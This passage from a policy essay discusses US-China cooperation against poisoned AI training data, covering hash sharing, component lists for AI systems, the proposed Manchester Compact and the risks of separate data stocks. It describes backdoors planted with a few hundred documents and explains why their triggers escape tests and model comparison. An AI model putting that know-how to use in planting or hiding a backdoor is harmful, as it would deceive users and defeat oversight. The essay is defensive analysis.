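| Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | Possible, under incident disclosure |

The NSA and its partners openly published the joint guidance, which includes advice on hashes and signatures, so a Chinese engineer can follow it without any agreement between governments. An earlier set of guidelines for secure AI development, from agencies in 18 countries, is available in simplified Chinese on an Australian government website. Agencies can share methods this way, but an engineer who finds a bad file still needs somewhere to send its hash.

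The AI institutes are closer to being a working network. Bucknall and colleagues describe a pilot exercise in which members tested models with software that Britain and Singapore had built. These tests are run on finished models, so they could catch a planted falsehood but would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers didn't know. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as a counterpart to the institutes, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

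An ingredient list records the models, datasets and software that go into an AI system. In the Beijing and California case, a hospital that had bought the coding assistant could use the list to find out whether the bad dataset went into it, provided the list gave the version. In 2025, the German and Italian cybersecurity agencies led a G7 paper on a shared format for these lists. In China, Tencent uses such a list to help monitor flaws in its AI systems, according to a March 2026 report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. If the G7 and Chinese formats were compatible, a warning about a dataset would mean the same thing in China and the United States.

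After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments could use the channel to discuss poisoned public datasets if they agreed to treat these as incidents. In Shenzhen two months later, President Trump said the countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither statement was about training data.

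Britain's Manchester Compact has more potential, though it is still only a proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. China belongs to the G20, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that China's own safety framework calls for global AI rules through the G20 and other groups.

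### The Chinese case for cooperation

On the day the security ministry issued its April notice on AI "poisoning", Chinese experts called for international action. In the Chinese edition of Global Times, Guo Yuandan quotes Liu Yan, a security specialist at the company Qi-Anxin, who pointed out that someone in one country can use servers in a second to attack users in a third, so no country's law covers the whole operation. Guo compares the necessary cooperation to sharing intelligence on terrorism.

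Liu also wanted a national whitelist of vetted training data, with only models trained on it allowed in critical infrastructure. A country could vet its own data this way and still warn others about corrupted data. Guo overstates the evidence for the threat by writing that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 130 billion parameters, when the largest model in that experiment had 13 billion.

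The Tsinghua report makes a more careful argument, concentrating on terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. One of its authors, the legal scholar Li Qiang, lists data poisoning and backdoors among the methods they might use. This focus is diplomatically useful because neither government has to accuse the other, but it would be less useful if the evidence in a real case implicated a government.

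Li also describes plans for Chinese industry standards on sharing threat information, including a common format. These standards could help identify poisoning, among other attacks. Qi Haotian of Peking University recommends that China and the United States start with narrow, practical problems and build trust through repeated exchanges. A short list of hashes would suit that approach. The two governments could begin with files that are already public, leave out any claim about who was responsible, and check whether each other's entries were accurate.

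In the Tsinghua report, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the center, writes that major powers hesitate to exchange intelligence and models because they fear leaks. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, complains in the same report that Western governments have shifted from AI "safety" to AI "security", which makes cooperation harder. The complaint has some merit, but China's security ministry also treats AI largely as a matter of national security, and the two-day rule gives foreigners a specific reason to be cautious.

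### Would separate data limit the damage?

Someone who distrusts all these channels could argue that countries would be safer with separate stocks of training data, so that one poisoned file couldn't affect everyone. Staheli warned the US-China commission that American developers depend on overlapping snapshots of the web, which supports part of this argument. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* also mentions comparing predictions from several models to make a system more resilient.

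Suppose two countries each have one main model, and each model has about a 5% chance of containing a backdoor. If both models are trained on a shared dataset that has a 4% chance of being poisoned, and each country's other data adds an independent 1% risk, the chance that both models have a backdoor is about 4%. If the countries shared no data and their 5% risks were independent, that chance would be 0.25%.

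That is a sixteenfold reduction in the chance that both models fail together. But neither country's model is any safer, and the chance that at least one of the two has a backdoor rises from about 6% to almost 10%. Separating the data helps people who can switch to the other country's model when their own fails, or compare the two. A government that separates its data to protect its sovereignty may be the least willing to let people do either.

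Comparing models' answers works best for ordinary planted falsehoods. If two models give different answers about whether a dam is cracked, a user knows to check. Comparison works poorly for a backdoor, because the models' answers match until someone uses the trigger. It also works poorly on political subjects, where an American and a Chinese model may give different answers so often that a planted one doesn't stand out.

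The 0.25% figure also holds only if the two stocks are independent. Yandex builds on Alibaba's weights, American companies build products on Chinese models, and Chinese companies train on the output of American models. Any of these links could carry a fault from one country to another, even if their original datasets had nothing in common. An attacker who wanted to reach both countries might also need only 500 poisoned documents instead of 250, which would not be much harder.

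Zable and Verhulst report a related concern among data specialists, who want backup copies of public data in several places in case of cyberattacks or political disruption. Copies protect against loss but need more storage and energy. A copy made after a poisoning attack doesn't protect against it, and an older copy helps only people who know which version was still clean.

Separate data would also change which warnings were worth sharing. Two countries with no files in common would gain little from exchanging hashes of bad files, but they could still learn from each other's detection methods. The more public files American and Chinese developers have in common, the more each country has to gain from the other's hashes.
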